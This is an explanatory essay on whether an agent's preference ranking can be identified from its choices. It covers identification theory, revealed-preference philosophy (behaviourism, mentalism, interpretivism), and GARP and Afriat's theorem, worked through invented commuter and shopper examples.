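# Can an agent's ranking of actions be identified from its behaviour?

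## What it means to identify a ranking from behaviour

Identifying an agent's preferences from its behaviour means using a record of what it did to work out how it ranks the actions available to it. The agent may be anything that takes one action when others were available, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists have studied the problem since the 1930s under the name "revealed preference", the inference that a chosen option ranks at least as high as the options passed over. Statisticians, philosophers and game theorists have their own versions of the problem, as do machine learning researchers who want a machine to learn a person's goals by watching that person work. A longer record sometimes helps, but often the obstacle is one that more observation cannot remove.

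### A commuter and her record

In an invented example, Ana can travel to work by bus, train or bicycle on any day. For two years, an observer records the weather each morning and how she travels. She cycles every dry morning and takes the train every rainy one.

The observer wants to know how Ana ranks bus, train and bicycle on a wet morning. The city will raise the cycle path above flood level in the spring, and the observer also wants to know how she will rank the three on wet mornings after that. A third question is where a tram would have stood in her ranking if the city had built the line that the council once voted down. The observer can answer the question about the path by watching Ana after the spring, but can never answer the one about the tram by observation, because she will never have a tram to pass up.

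A *preference ranking* orders options from better to worse, with ties allowed. The *menu* is the set of options available at one choice, here bus, train and bicycle. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) describe an agent by a choice function, which picks one option from every menu the agent might face. A ranking accounts for the choices if the option picked is always the top one on the menu. Consistency tests, which come later, check whether any ranking can do so. Ana's record contains much less information than a choice function because it covers only one menu, in two kinds of weather.

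A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. If Ana ranks train over bus over bicycle, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1. When results are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, and so do the agent's *beliefs*, which are the probabilities it assigns to events or to the results of its actions. For example, Ana may think, rightly or wrongly, that the path floods on one wet morning in three. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "cycle if dry, train if wet". Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it more generally as a probability for each action in each state, which allows for agents that don't always act the same way in the same state. After two years, the observer knows Ana's policy for the kinds of morning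 she has faced, but must still infer the utilities and beliefs that produced it.

### Identification

Let θ be a complete hypothesis about the agent (its utilities, beliefs and way of choosing), and let P_θ be the probability distribution of the data if θ is true. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the standard definition, under which θ is *identified* when the map from θ to P_θ is one-to-one, so that different hypotheses always imply different distributions. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when they imply the same distribution, so that anything Ana might do has the same probability under both.

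Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, gives a more usable definition. θ is identified if, given the model, everything that an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would show determines θ uniquely. A new kind of observation can therefore identify what more observations of the old kind could not. Because the definition takes the model as given, identification always rests on assumptions. Lewbel stresses that this is true even of randomised experiments, where the analyst still has to assume, for instance, that subjects do not drop out in a way that distorts the comparison.

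A ranking is one feature of a complete hypothesis, and it can be identified even when the complete hypothesis is not. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state that a function of θ is identifiable if it takes the same value at all observationally equivalent hypotheses. For example, utilities of 3, 2, 1 and of 100, 2, 1 predict the same choices among sure things, so those choices cannot distinguish between them, but both give the same ranking.

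When the data are consistent with several values, those values form the *identified set*, which contains every value observationally equivalent to the true one. Suppose Ana's ranking has no ties and she always takes the option she ranks highest. Three options can be ranked in six orders. Her taking the train on wet mornings rules out four of them and leaves two, train–bus–bicycle and train–bicycle–bus. (With ties allowed, six of the thirteen possible rankings remain.) The data therefore identify her top option but not the order of the other two. Another ten years of wet mornings with the same menu would leave the same two orders, but one wet morning with a rail strike would reduce them to one, because she would have to choose between the bus and the bicycle.

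This differs from sampling error, which shrinks with more data. Suppose Ana were less regular, and one hypothesis implied that she takes the train on 60 per cent of wet mornings while a rival implied 50 per cent. If the true figure is 50, an observer who chooses the higher one whenever the recorded share is at least 55 per cent will be wrong about 41 per cent of the time after twenty wet mornings, but less than 3 per cent of the time after four hundred. More data helps here because the two hypotheses imply different distributions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, reserved it for limits on what can be inferred "even from an infinite number of observations", a phrase Basse and Bojinov quote.

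### Two worlds with one record

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves a short, exact result about how much someone who must name the agent's best action loses when the agent's ranking cannot be identified. The paper studies language models that draw on a person's diaries and messages, but the proof does not involve language models.

Suppose two possible worlds, W₀ and W₁, give the same probability distribution over the entire record, but the agent's best action is a₀ in W₀ and a different action, a₁, in W₁. A procedure, possibly randomized, takes only the record as input and names an action. Its input has the same distribution in both worlds, so its output also has the same distribution, Q. The procedure is right with probability Q(a₀) in W₀ and Q(a₁) in W₁. Since a₀ and a₁ are different outputs, these probabilities add up to at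 most one, so the smaller is at most one half. Any such procedure is therefore wrong with probability at least one half in at least one of the two worlds, however long the record is.

In world W₀, Ana takes the train in the rain because she hates getting wet. In world W₁, she doesn't mind the rain but takes the train because she believes the path floods and would make her late. Her recorded behaviour is the same in both worlds. On a rainy spring day when she knows the path is safe, however, she takes the train in W₀ and cycles in W₁. An observer who predicts "train" with probability 0.8 is wrong 20 per cent of the time in W₀ and 80 per cent of the time in W₁. Tossing a fair coin is wrong half the time in both, and no procedure based on her record has a lower worst-case error rate. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a similar example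 for a medical AI. Two world models (internal pictures of what causes what) agree on everything observed about two treatments, but lead to different recommendations once a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure.

The bound concerns the worst case. An observer who thinks W₀ nine times as likely as W₁ can predict "train" and expect to be wrong only one time in ten, but the observer did not get those odds from the record and cannot use it to correct them. If k worlds share a record and each has a different best action, the same addition shows that in at least one of them the procedure is right at most one time in k.

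The two Anas are the limiting case of a general result about testing. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) states as a standard fact that, with two hypotheses, the worst-case error of any test is at least half of one minus this distance. The bound follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a textbook, gives the lemma and shows that comparing likelihoods minimises the sum of the two error probabilities. In the 60-against-50 case, the distance approaches 1 and the bound approaches 0 as the mornings add up, but for the two Anas the distance is always 0, so the bound stays at one half however many mornings are observed.

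The argument requires the whole record to have the same distribution in both worlds, and Alpay and Alpay name what can make this premise false.

- *Interventions.* Somebody gives Ana clothing that keeps her perfectly dry. If she hates getting wet she now cycles in the rain; if she fears a flood she still takes the train.
- *Reliable declarations.* The observer asks her. The word "reliable" is doing the work, because if both Anas would blame the floods (it sounds less fussy), the answer is one more observation with the same distribution.
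- *Restrictions on the possible worlds.* The observer assumes that Ana's beliefs match the true frequencies, which econometricians call rational expectations, and finds that the path floods once a year. The Ana who fears floods every time it rains drops out.

Restrictions take the least effort of the three and are the easiest to get wrong. If Ana does exaggerate the floods, the assumption still fits her record perfectly but gives the wrong forecast for spring. Rawat and Rust give the same warning about another common restriction, in which the analyst fixes the reward of one action in every state beforehand.

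An observer can also decline to answer, which is not the same as giving advice. Alpay and Alpay imagine someone deciding whether to join a church, not to join, or to postpone. They describe two worlds in which all the messages and reported feelings are the same, but the person has a different preference about commitment that they have not yet expressed. Alpay and Alpay's ideal procedure returns "unresolved". They distinguish this from "postpone", which is one of the person's three options and may be the worst of them.

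### Three things that "counterfactual preference" can mean

Writers use the phrase for at least three things, and the obstacles to identifying them differ.

It can mean a ranking in a situation that has not arisen, such as Ana's ranking of the tram, an ordinary option that she happens not to have been offered. Rubinstein and Salant's example is what a man would do if he became emperor of Rome. Such a ranking can still be identified if every hypothesis that fits the record implies the same ranking in that situation. If the observer may assume that Ana cares only about price, journey time and staying dry, and the record shows how she trades these off, then the observer can work out where she ranks the tram from its planned fare and timetable. If the hypotheses imply different rankings of the tram, the two-world bound applies.

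The phrase can also mean a ranking of things that nobody can give the agent to choose between. Suppose two friends without telephones must each go to the lake or to the station. Both would most like to meet at the lake, then to meet at the station, and would least like to miss each other. One friend's choices can show that she prefers meeting at the lake to going to the station while the other waits at the lake, and the same with the places swapped. They cannot show that she prefers meeting at the lake to meeting at the station, because she controls only where she goes herself. This example adapts Rubinstein and Salant's coordination game. An observer faces a similar difficulty in learning whether Ana would rather have no choice at all, because finding out would require letting her choose. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) ran a laboratory experiment on redistribution, together with surveys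 about consequential economic decisions, to study cases where choosing brings guilt, pride or anxiety. They found that methods based on revealed preference mismeasured welfare, including methods that let people choose between menus.

Finally, a counterfactual preference can be one that a person actually has, about what would have happened otherwise. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a person who takes an exciting but risky job, loses it, and finds unemployment worse because they know a safe job was on offer. They also describe a hospital with one kidney and two equally deserving patients, where most people find the death of one less bad if a fair lottery decided who got the kidney. Such preferences concern actual choices, and people act on them.

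Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study utilities that depend on the action taken and on the outcomes of all the actions, including those not taken. In one of their examples, a judge either releases an arrestee or sets cash bail. One in six of those released is rearrested before trial, compared with one in seven of those on bail. Suppose the judge gives a rearrest that bail causes twice the weight of one that bail prevents. If each person's outcomes under release and bail are independent, then in every 42 cases bail causes 5 rearrests and prevents 6, and the judge should release. But nobody sees both outcomes for the same arrestee, and the two rates are equally compatible with bail causing no rearrests and preventing 1 in every 42 cases, in which case the judge should set bail. The judge's values are the same in both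 calculations, and she could not work out which action they favour even with complete data on rearrests. Koch and colleagues note that this difficulty disappears for utilities that are additive across the possible outcomes, since the expected utility then depends only on the rearrest rate under each action.

### Predicting an agent and knowing what it prefers

An observer can predict what Ana will do next Tuesday from her policy and a weather forecast. As long as nothing relevant changes, the observer doesn't need to know why she takes the train. Rawat and Rust describe two traditions that don't try to recover an agent's reasons. Reduced-form econometrics summarises behaviour, and imitation learning copies it. Neither requires assuming that the agent is rational.

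A ranking can predict an agent's choices and still be completely wrong about the agent's preferences. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person whose happiness an observer can measure and who, because of a fault in their "operating system", always chooses the action that makes them least happy. The choices are consistent, so a ranking fitted to them predicts every one, but it is the reverse of the person's real ranking. Conversely, an observer might know for certain that Ana is indifferent between bus and train, and so be unable to predict which she will take.

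Knowing an agent's preferences is useful when conditions change or when somebody has to judge whether a change is for the better. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and has varied it so little that past purchases show almost nothing directly about how people would behave at a lower rate. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the owners would do under other taxes. The researchers found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The claim about welfare relies on the estimated preferences, because a summary of past purchases could not have supported it. It therefore holds only if the assumptions used to infer preferences from purchases were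 right, and the purchases alone could not test all of them.

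## Whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a state behind it

Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person with a faulty "operating system" who consistently chooses against their own real ranking. Some economists would reject that description because they hold that a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses, so a ranking that fits everything the person would ever choose can't be wrong. Philosophers call this position *behaviourism* about preferences. *Mentalists* hold that a preference is a state of mind that causes choices. *Interpretivists* hold that an agent has whatever preferences the best overall interpretation of the agent assigns. People in all three camps could agree about everything Ana does and still disagree about whether her record can mislead an observer.

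### Preferences as patterns of choice

Behaviourism about preferences grew out of a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson, who tried to replace utility in the theory of demand with restrictions on observable purchases, because economists widely thought that nobody could measure utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes how this programme, which was meant to eliminate preferences, ended up supplying tools for estimating them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that anyone whose purchases meet suitable restrictions buys exactly as if maximising a utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite set of choices.

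Two claims often accompany these tools. The first is that economists should accept only choices as evidence, and the second is that preferences are nothing over and above choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that the first does not imply the second. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List's target is the 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics" by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold both claims and think that two theories have the same content if they predict the same choices. The game theorist Ken Binmore, quoted in Vredenburgh's *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), holds that Pandora's choosing b is our reason for saying that she prefers b to a. He calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to say that she chooses b because it has more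 utility for her.

The definition covers only economists' technical use of "preference". As Beck notes, a behaviourist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and be referring to a state of mind.

If behaviourists are right, part of Ana's ranking needs no inference. She took the train on wet mornings when she could have cycled, and making that choice just is ranking the train at least as high as the bicycle on such mornings. The rest of the ranking is as uncertain as before. Beck quotes Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's description of how economists usually fill it in: they choose a family of utility functions, fit it to the choices on the menus they have seen, and use the fitted function to predict choices on the others. We can't learn whether Ana would take the bus or the bicycle during a rail strike by defining preferences as choices, because she hasn't made that choice.

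Even the observed part depends on how the observer describes the options. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, stacked alphabetically, and chooses A. An observer concludes that he prefers A to B, but he ignores what is in the files and takes whichever is on top. "A over B" and "top over bottom" both describe the choice correctly, and they imply different choices only when somebody turns the pile over. A behaviourist therefore has to decide what counts as the same option before there is any pattern to call a preference, and past choices may not settle that.

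### Preferences about things nobody chooses

People also have preferences about matters on which nobody will ever ask them to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's example of war in the twenty-second century is clearer, because most people who have the preference will be dead by then.

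1. If preferences are choices, a person prefers one thing to another only if she at some time chooses the first when she could have had the second.
2. Many people now alive prefer a peaceful twenty-second century to one with a world war.
3. They will never choose between the two.
4. Therefore preferences are not choices.

The conclusion follows, so a behaviourist has to reject one of the premises. The third withstands the objection that people can do small things that bear on the matter, because the argument requires only a few people who have the preference and do none of those things. Someone who gives money to a disarmament campaign could be said to choose a slightly lower probability of war, but her neighbour, who wants peace just as much, gives nothing because he thinks such campaigns achieve nothing.

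A behaviourist might instead accept the second premise in the everyday sense of "prefer" but deny that such preferences are useful in economics. That is hard to reconcile with how economists explain behaviour. To explain why both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, they start from each player's ranking of the four possible outcomes, and Beck observes that neither player can choose an outcome. Voters can't choose the outcome of an election either, since each controls only their own vote.

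Most defenders of the choice view therefore revise the first premise. They take a preference to be a disposition, so that a person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it were she offered both. She can have this disposition even if the offer never comes, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Almost anyone offered the choice between peace and a world war would choose peace, so the revised view gives the right answer in the problem case.

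The dispositional account does less well where the offer itself would change the ranking. Suppose the council is deciding between a tram line past Ana's door and one through a poorer district. Ana hopes for the first, but if the council let her decide, she would feel bound to choose the second. Her hope and her disposition are both real, and they conflict. The behaviourist can answer that the options differ, because "past my door, by the council's decision" is not the same as "past my door, by mine". That seems right, but then no offer to Ana could include the outcome she hopes for, and the dispositional account does not cover how she ranks it. The war example has a milder form of the same weakness, because asking what someone would choose if she could decide the history of a century means asking about a person with powers and responsibilities that she does not have.

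The reply also creates a problem for anyone who adopted the choice view to avoid inference. An observer can't see what Ana would choose in circumstances she never meets, just as they can't see what she feels. If hypothetical choices count, her ranking depends on more than her recorded choices, and the observer can get it wrong. A behaviourist who accepts dispositions therefore has to make the same inferences as a mentalist to find out where Ana ranks the tram. The two still disagree about the person with the faulty operating system, because on the mentalist's view an observer could know everything that person would choose without knowing what they prefer.

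### Preferences as causes of choice

Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists are already mentalists in practice, though some say otherwise, because they treat preferences as subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs. Dietrich and List reach a similar conclusion from general principles of science. They argue that researchers in a normal science treat what their best theories posit as real, as physicists treat electrons, unless they have special reasons to doubt the theories. Economics is a normal science, and our best theories of decision posit preferences and beliefs, so economists should treat both as real.

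The first step needs the most scrutiny. Someone could accept that the theories contain utility functions and deny that these stand for anything mental. Dietrich and List answer with *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a preference if it plays the role of directing the agent's actions, whatever it is made of. This makes the premise easy to defend, but it also makes mentalism a rather weak claim. Vredenburgh objects that functionalists ascribe mental states to things that intuitively have none. It also becomes hard to say how a state known only by its role in directing choices differs from a disposition to choose. The argument does show, more narrowly, that an economist who relies on preferences in her best theory can't dismiss them just because nobody has seen one.

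For a mentalist, "identifiable from behaviour" means that the agent has a ranking and that behaviour, under stated assumptions, rules out every other ranking. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen to show how behaviour may fail to do this. A dinner guest who takes larger apples over smaller ones at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small remain, she takes the small. Her first choice puts medium above small and her second reverses that order, so no ranking of apples fits both. It would be a mistake to call her irrational. She may like large apples but follow a rule against taking the largest. Perhaps she ranks each apple together with how it looks to take it, or perhaps she wants her host's approval. These explanations can all predict the same choices. Dietrich and List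 think that one may still be correct, and that what she says, psychological data and her behaviour in related situations could help to show which.

Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" criticises economists for giving a person a single ranking and expecting it to represent both what she chooses and what is good for her. One ranking cannot represent both when she acts from commitment, as people sometimes do, and chooses something she knows is worse for her. Such choices may follow a regular pattern, yet an observer may learn nothing from them about her welfare.

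Hausman agrees that preferences are not rankings by self-interest. He takes a preference to be what he calls a total subjective comparative evaluation, which Beck explains as a ranking of options in the light of every consideration that matters. On this definition the guest does prefer the medium apple, because her manners are among those considerations. The definition helps an observer who wants to predict her choice, because the ranking reflects everything that influences it except her beliefs and the options open to her. It is less useful to a host who wants to know which apple she would enjoy, because even someone who has identified her total ranking at the table still has to find out how much of it is due to appetite.

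### The recent defences and Beck's reply

Several philosophers have recently defended the choice view. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma bases her case on how finely a theorist has to describe the options. In Beck's retelling of her example, an agent drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both days into one consistent ranking, the theorist must rank options such as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to anything so specific. On the relaxed day the agent thinks only that she likes coffee. The detailed ranking would then be the theorist's summary of her choices, and nothing in her mind would correspond to it. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends first finding the ranking that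 captures the choices, then asking which states of mind explain it.

Beck replies that a preference need not be a conscious thought. It can be the whole mechanism that yields coffee on some days and tea on others, even if the agent is aware of only parts of it. He imagines an observer who sees this agent only on days without meetings and fits a ranking with coffee always above tea. The ranking accurately summarises her observed choices but is false as an account of what produces them, and it will wrongly predict coffee on the morning of her next meeting. Beck takes this to show that the mentalist's ranking has a content that the behaviourist's lacks. His argument works against a behaviourist who counts only actual choices, but one who also counts possible choices can call the ranking false too, because the agent was disposed all along to take tea before meetings. Neither the mentalist nor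 the behaviourist could have detected the error from the recorded choices.

Beliefs raise a separate problem for behaviourists. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado has not shown a taste for wasabi. Thoma concedes, in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), that a revealed preference theorist must therefore accept a "limited mentalism" in describing the options. On Beck's account of her proposal, the descriptions must agree with the agent's beliefs and include any feature that would change the choice if the agent believed it was present. Beck objects that these are the features the agent's preferences respond to, so the descriptions reintroduce preferences under another name. He may be right that the two ways of describing options require the same information. But if an observer who knows the agent's beliefs can find the relevant features by varying the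 options' features and watching what she chooses, that information comes from her choices, which is all that many behaviourists wanted.

Christopher Clarke, another defender whom Beck discusses, treats "preference" in economics as a technical term, so objections that rely on the word's ordinary meaning would not apply. A behaviourist can say that preferring falafel to kebab just means choosing falafel in certain circumstances, which include the agent's beliefs. Beck, following Francesco Guala, replies that including beliefs brings back the psychology that behaviourists set out to remove.

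Another dispute is over whether a preference can explain a choice if it is only a pattern of choice. If preferring coffee means choosing it, the preference can hardly explain why someone chooses it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds by adopting an account of explanation on which, roughly, a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns and need not cite causes.

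In her 2023 article, Vredenburgh goes further and argues that dispositions to choose can themselves be causes. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of agent, dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each agent stays where it is if the share of its neighbours that are its own kind is at or above a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell where that would be true. With groups of roughly equal size and a common threshold, the final pattern is random when the threshold is below one third and segregated when it is above. Changing the threshold changes the pattern, so on a standard account of causation the threshold helps to cause it. The pattern is the same whether a dog has its threshold because it detests cats or because it wants a mixed neighbourhood in which at least 40 per cent of its neighbours are dogs. She argues that in such cases the disposition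 explains the pattern better than the psychology does, because many different states of mind would produce it.

This is a good defence of one kind of social science, but it does little to help identify a particular agent's ranking. Vredenburgh grants that psychological information often explains a single person's choices more robustly, and that a person's reasons can explain choices among new options where a revealed preference cannot. Those are the choices an observer of Ana wants to predict. Nobody can work out what a given dog will do on a changed grid just from knowing that many motives lead to the same behaviour on the original one.

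Beck argues against treating choices as causes of other choices. In standard theory, an agent who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss that wins coffee on heads to one that wins tea on heads, where tails wins nothing in either. Suppose somebody jogs her arm so that she takes the tea. Whatever made her favour coffee hasn't changed, so it still inclines her to the toss for coffee. If the first choice directly caused the second, she would choose the toss for tea. The natural conclusion is that the two choices have a common cause. A behaviourist could answer that a jogged arm doesn't change the agent's disposition and that only a change of disposition counts, but Beck would then ask how this position differs from functionalism.

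Beck takes his most useful example for identification from Guala. Tony and Vince both decline to contribute to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give and regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. They make the same choice but would behave differently if the neighbours became generous, and Tony's regret is a clue to this before it happens. A behaviourist can wait for the neighbours to give and see what Tony does, but Beck argues that she has no plain account of why his regret was a clue beforehand. He concludes that economists can keep the tools that Samuelson's programme produced but should not restrict their evidence to choices. Regret often shows in behaviour too, so an observer who looks only at choices misses some of the behavioural evidence.

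### Preferences as the best interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each developed a version of the idea that we find out what someone wants by making sense of the person as a whole. An interpreter assigns preferences and beliefs together, and for a speaker also the meanings of words. A good interpretation makes the agent's beliefs mostly reasonable and its actions mostly sensible given those beliefs. Davidson called this requirement charity, and Dietrich and List appeal to it when they refuse to call the dinner guest irrational. Dennett stressed how well such interpretations predict behaviour. Drawing on him, Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that appears in the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. If we suppose that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen, we can also predict that it will go to the living room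 if the smell of food comes from there. A neurophysiological account of the same movements would be hopelessly complicated.

Interpretivists, like behaviourists, tie preferences closely to what agents do and would do, but they don't assume that each choice reveals a preference. A choice can be a slip if treating it as one makes better sense of the rest of the person's conduct, and Tony's regret counts as evidence in the same way as his refusal to pay. On this view, a ranking is identifiable from behaviour if every interpretation that makes the best sense of all the behaviour includes it.

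Several interpretations may fit an agent's behaviour equally well. Dietrich and List call this *underdetermination* if one of them is correct but the evidence does not show which, and *indeterminacy* if there is no fact about which is correct. Their example of harmless indeterminacy is the scale of a utility function. If an agent maximises expected utility, utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for three outcomes predict the same choices among gambles as utilities of 10, 12 and 16, because the second set is the first doubled with ten added. The ranking of the outcomes is the same in both sets, and most economists would say that neither set is the agent's real one, much as no temperature is really in Celsius rather than Fahrenheit.

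A tie between interpretations with different rankings would matter more. Imagine that everything the dinner guest does, says and would do fits two accounts equally well. In one she prefers the large apple but gives it up for the sake of manners, and in the other she doesn't want it in company at all. A mentalist can insist that she either made a sacrifice or did not. Dennett was willing to accept that no deeper fact decides such cases, which is sometimes a reason to stop looking for one. Lewis was more optimistic. He held that if two different interpretations both seemed perfect, philosophers had not yet found all the constraints on a good one, which is a reason to keep looking when a tie appears.

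The Ana who hates getting wet and the Ana who fears a flood would choose differently on a wet morning once the path is safe, so they do not tie in this way. Anyone who counts possible choices, whichever view of preference they hold, will say that Ana's ranking for that morning is a fact missing from the record, and the limit of one half on the observer's success applies. The limit would not apply in the same sense to a tie over everything the agent would ever do, because the proof starts from two worlds with different best actions, and an interpretivist would deny that such a tie describes two worlds.

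## What consistent choices reveal and what they leave open

Ana's record covers only one menu, so two years of it did not show how she ranks the bus against the bicycle. An observer has a much better chance of working out an agent's ranking if the agent chooses from many menus, knows what each option is, makes no mistakes and keeps the same tastes. Economists worked out how much such a record reveals by studying shoppers, who face a new menu whenever prices or their incomes change.

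### The axiom and the theorem

In another invented example, Ben spends a weekly budget on rice and beans and always likes having more of either. In the first week both cost 1 a kilo, and he buys six kilos of rice and four of beans, written (6,4), for 10. In the second week rice costs 1 and beans cost 3, and he buys (9,2) for 15. An observer can't tell from these purchases which bundle he ranks higher, because he could not afford either one when he bought the other. (9,2) would have cost 11 in the first week, and (6,4) would have cost 18 in the second.

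In the third week rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and Ben spends 14 on (6,4). This time (9,2) would have cost 13, leaving him enough for another kilo of rice. Since he could have bought (10,2) instead, he ranks (6,4) at least as high as (10,2). He ranks (10,2) above (9,2) because more is better, so this purchase alone shows that he ranks (6,4) above (9,2).

Crawford and Tian (2026) give the general rule in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*. A bundle bought at some prices is *directly revealed preferred* to every bundle that would have cost no more at those prices, and strictly so to every bundle that would have cost less. Chains also count, so if a is directly revealed preferred to b, and b to c, then a is revealed preferred to c. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that when one bundle is revealed preferred to another, the second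 is never directly and strictly revealed preferred to the first. Ben's three purchases satisfy GARP. They would violate it if he bought (9,2) in a fourth week, with both prices at 1 and 11 to spend, because (6,4) would have cost only 10.

Three conditions are equivalent by Afriat's theorem. Here x_i is the bundle bought on occasion i, p_i the prices on that occasion, and p·x the cost of bundle x at prices p.

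1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers U_i and λ_i > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j) for every i and j.
3. Some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantities fits all the purchases.

U_i is the utility of purchase i, and λ_j is what one more unit of money was worth on occasion j. The inequality limits how much better x_i can be than x_j, given what x_i would have cost when the shopper bought x_j instead. For Ben's first two purchases, with both λs set to 1, (9,2) can be at most 1 better than (6,4), and (6,4) at most 3 better than (9,2). Utilities of 0 for (6,4) and 1 for (9,2) satisfy both conditions, but so do 1 for (6,4) and 0 for (9,2). The third purchase adds the condition that (9,2) is worse than (6,4) by at least λ₃, which is positive, so every solution now ranks (6,4) above (9,2).

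Afriat's proof also uses the numbers to construct a utility function, whose value at each bundle x is the lowest of the values U_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i). With r kilos of rice and b of beans, the first solution gives the smaller of r + b − 10 and r + 3b − 14. The second gives the smaller of r + b − 9 and r + 3b − 15. Under both functions, nothing Ben could afford in either of the first two weeks beats what he bought that week, yet the functions rank his two bundles in opposite orders. Passing the test therefore shows that at least one ranking fits his choices, but not which of the fitting rankings is his.

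Inferring Ben's preferences from his purchases depends heavily on the assumption that he likes having more. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) point out in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that without some restriction of this kind, any choices fit an agent who is indifferent between everything. Yet, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, a finite number of purchases can never expose a failure of this assumption, known as monotonicity, or of continuity or concavity. If the purchases fit any utility function that always ranks some nearby bundle above the current one, they also fit one that is continuous, concave and increasing.

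When people choose from ordinary budgets, choices that satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) can always be explained by a convex preference, one that ranks a mixture at least as high as the worse of its ingredients. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) explains that GARP remains necessary on menus of any shape but may no longer guarantee that a convex preference fits. Suppose someone takes ten apples over ten pears, and on another day takes ten pears over six of each. GARP finds no cycle here. But a person with convex preferences would rank five of each at least as high as ten pears, and six of each higher still, so could not rank ten pears as high as six of each. Nishimura and colleagues extend the test to choices among lotteries and among payments at different dates by replacing "more is better" with whatever ordering everyone can be assumed to share. For money lotteries,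 that means preferring a better chance of larger prizes.

### How much a pass is worth

Some menus make the test easy to pass. If Ben had picked points at random along his first two budget lines, he would have violated GARP only if the first point fell in a particular quarter of its line and the second in a particular half of its line, so he would have passed seven times in eight. Crawford and Tian, following the economist Reinhard Selten, call the share of random choices that pass the Area. In their illustration, it rises from about 0.82 with two goods to 0.95 with three. They show that, for a fixed number of purchases, the Area approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying across goods.

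Choices violate consistency only if they contain a cycle of bundles, each revealed preferred to the next. Crawford and Tian prove that somewhere in every such cycle the shopper must have concentrated spending on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. Someone who divides money at random among hundreds of goods almost never does this, for much the same reason that hundreds of coin tosses almost never come up nearly all heads. In simulations calibrated to supermarket scanner data, the effect was large. A household that passes the consistency test with a long shopping list has therefore given very little evidence that it maximises anything, although the inferences from its purchases still hold if it does.

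Sizeable records of real choices usually contain some inconsistency, so economists measure how much. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes Afriat's measure, the critical cost efficiency index, which is the largest fraction e such that the choices become consistent when the observer counts only alternatives costing no more than e times what the agent spent. The paper adds that the index can equal 1 for data that fail GARP, when an alternative cost exactly as much as the purchase. If Ben made the conflicting purchase in the fourth week, his index would be about 0.93, because the conflict disappears once the observer ignores alternatives that would have saved him only 7 per cent, though the index doesn't establish whether to call that 7 per cent a mistake.

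### Varian's bounds

Even when many rankings fit a record of choices, they may agree on how to order many of the bundles. Ben must rank (7,4) above (6,4), since it has more rice. He must also rank (15,0) below (6,4), though he could not afford (15,0) in either week when he bought (6,4). He could afford it in the second week, when it cost exactly 15, but he chose (9,2), which ranks below (6,4). We cannot tell from his choices whether (4,7) ranks above or below (6,4), because (4,7) has less rice but more beans and cost more than he had in each of the three weeks.

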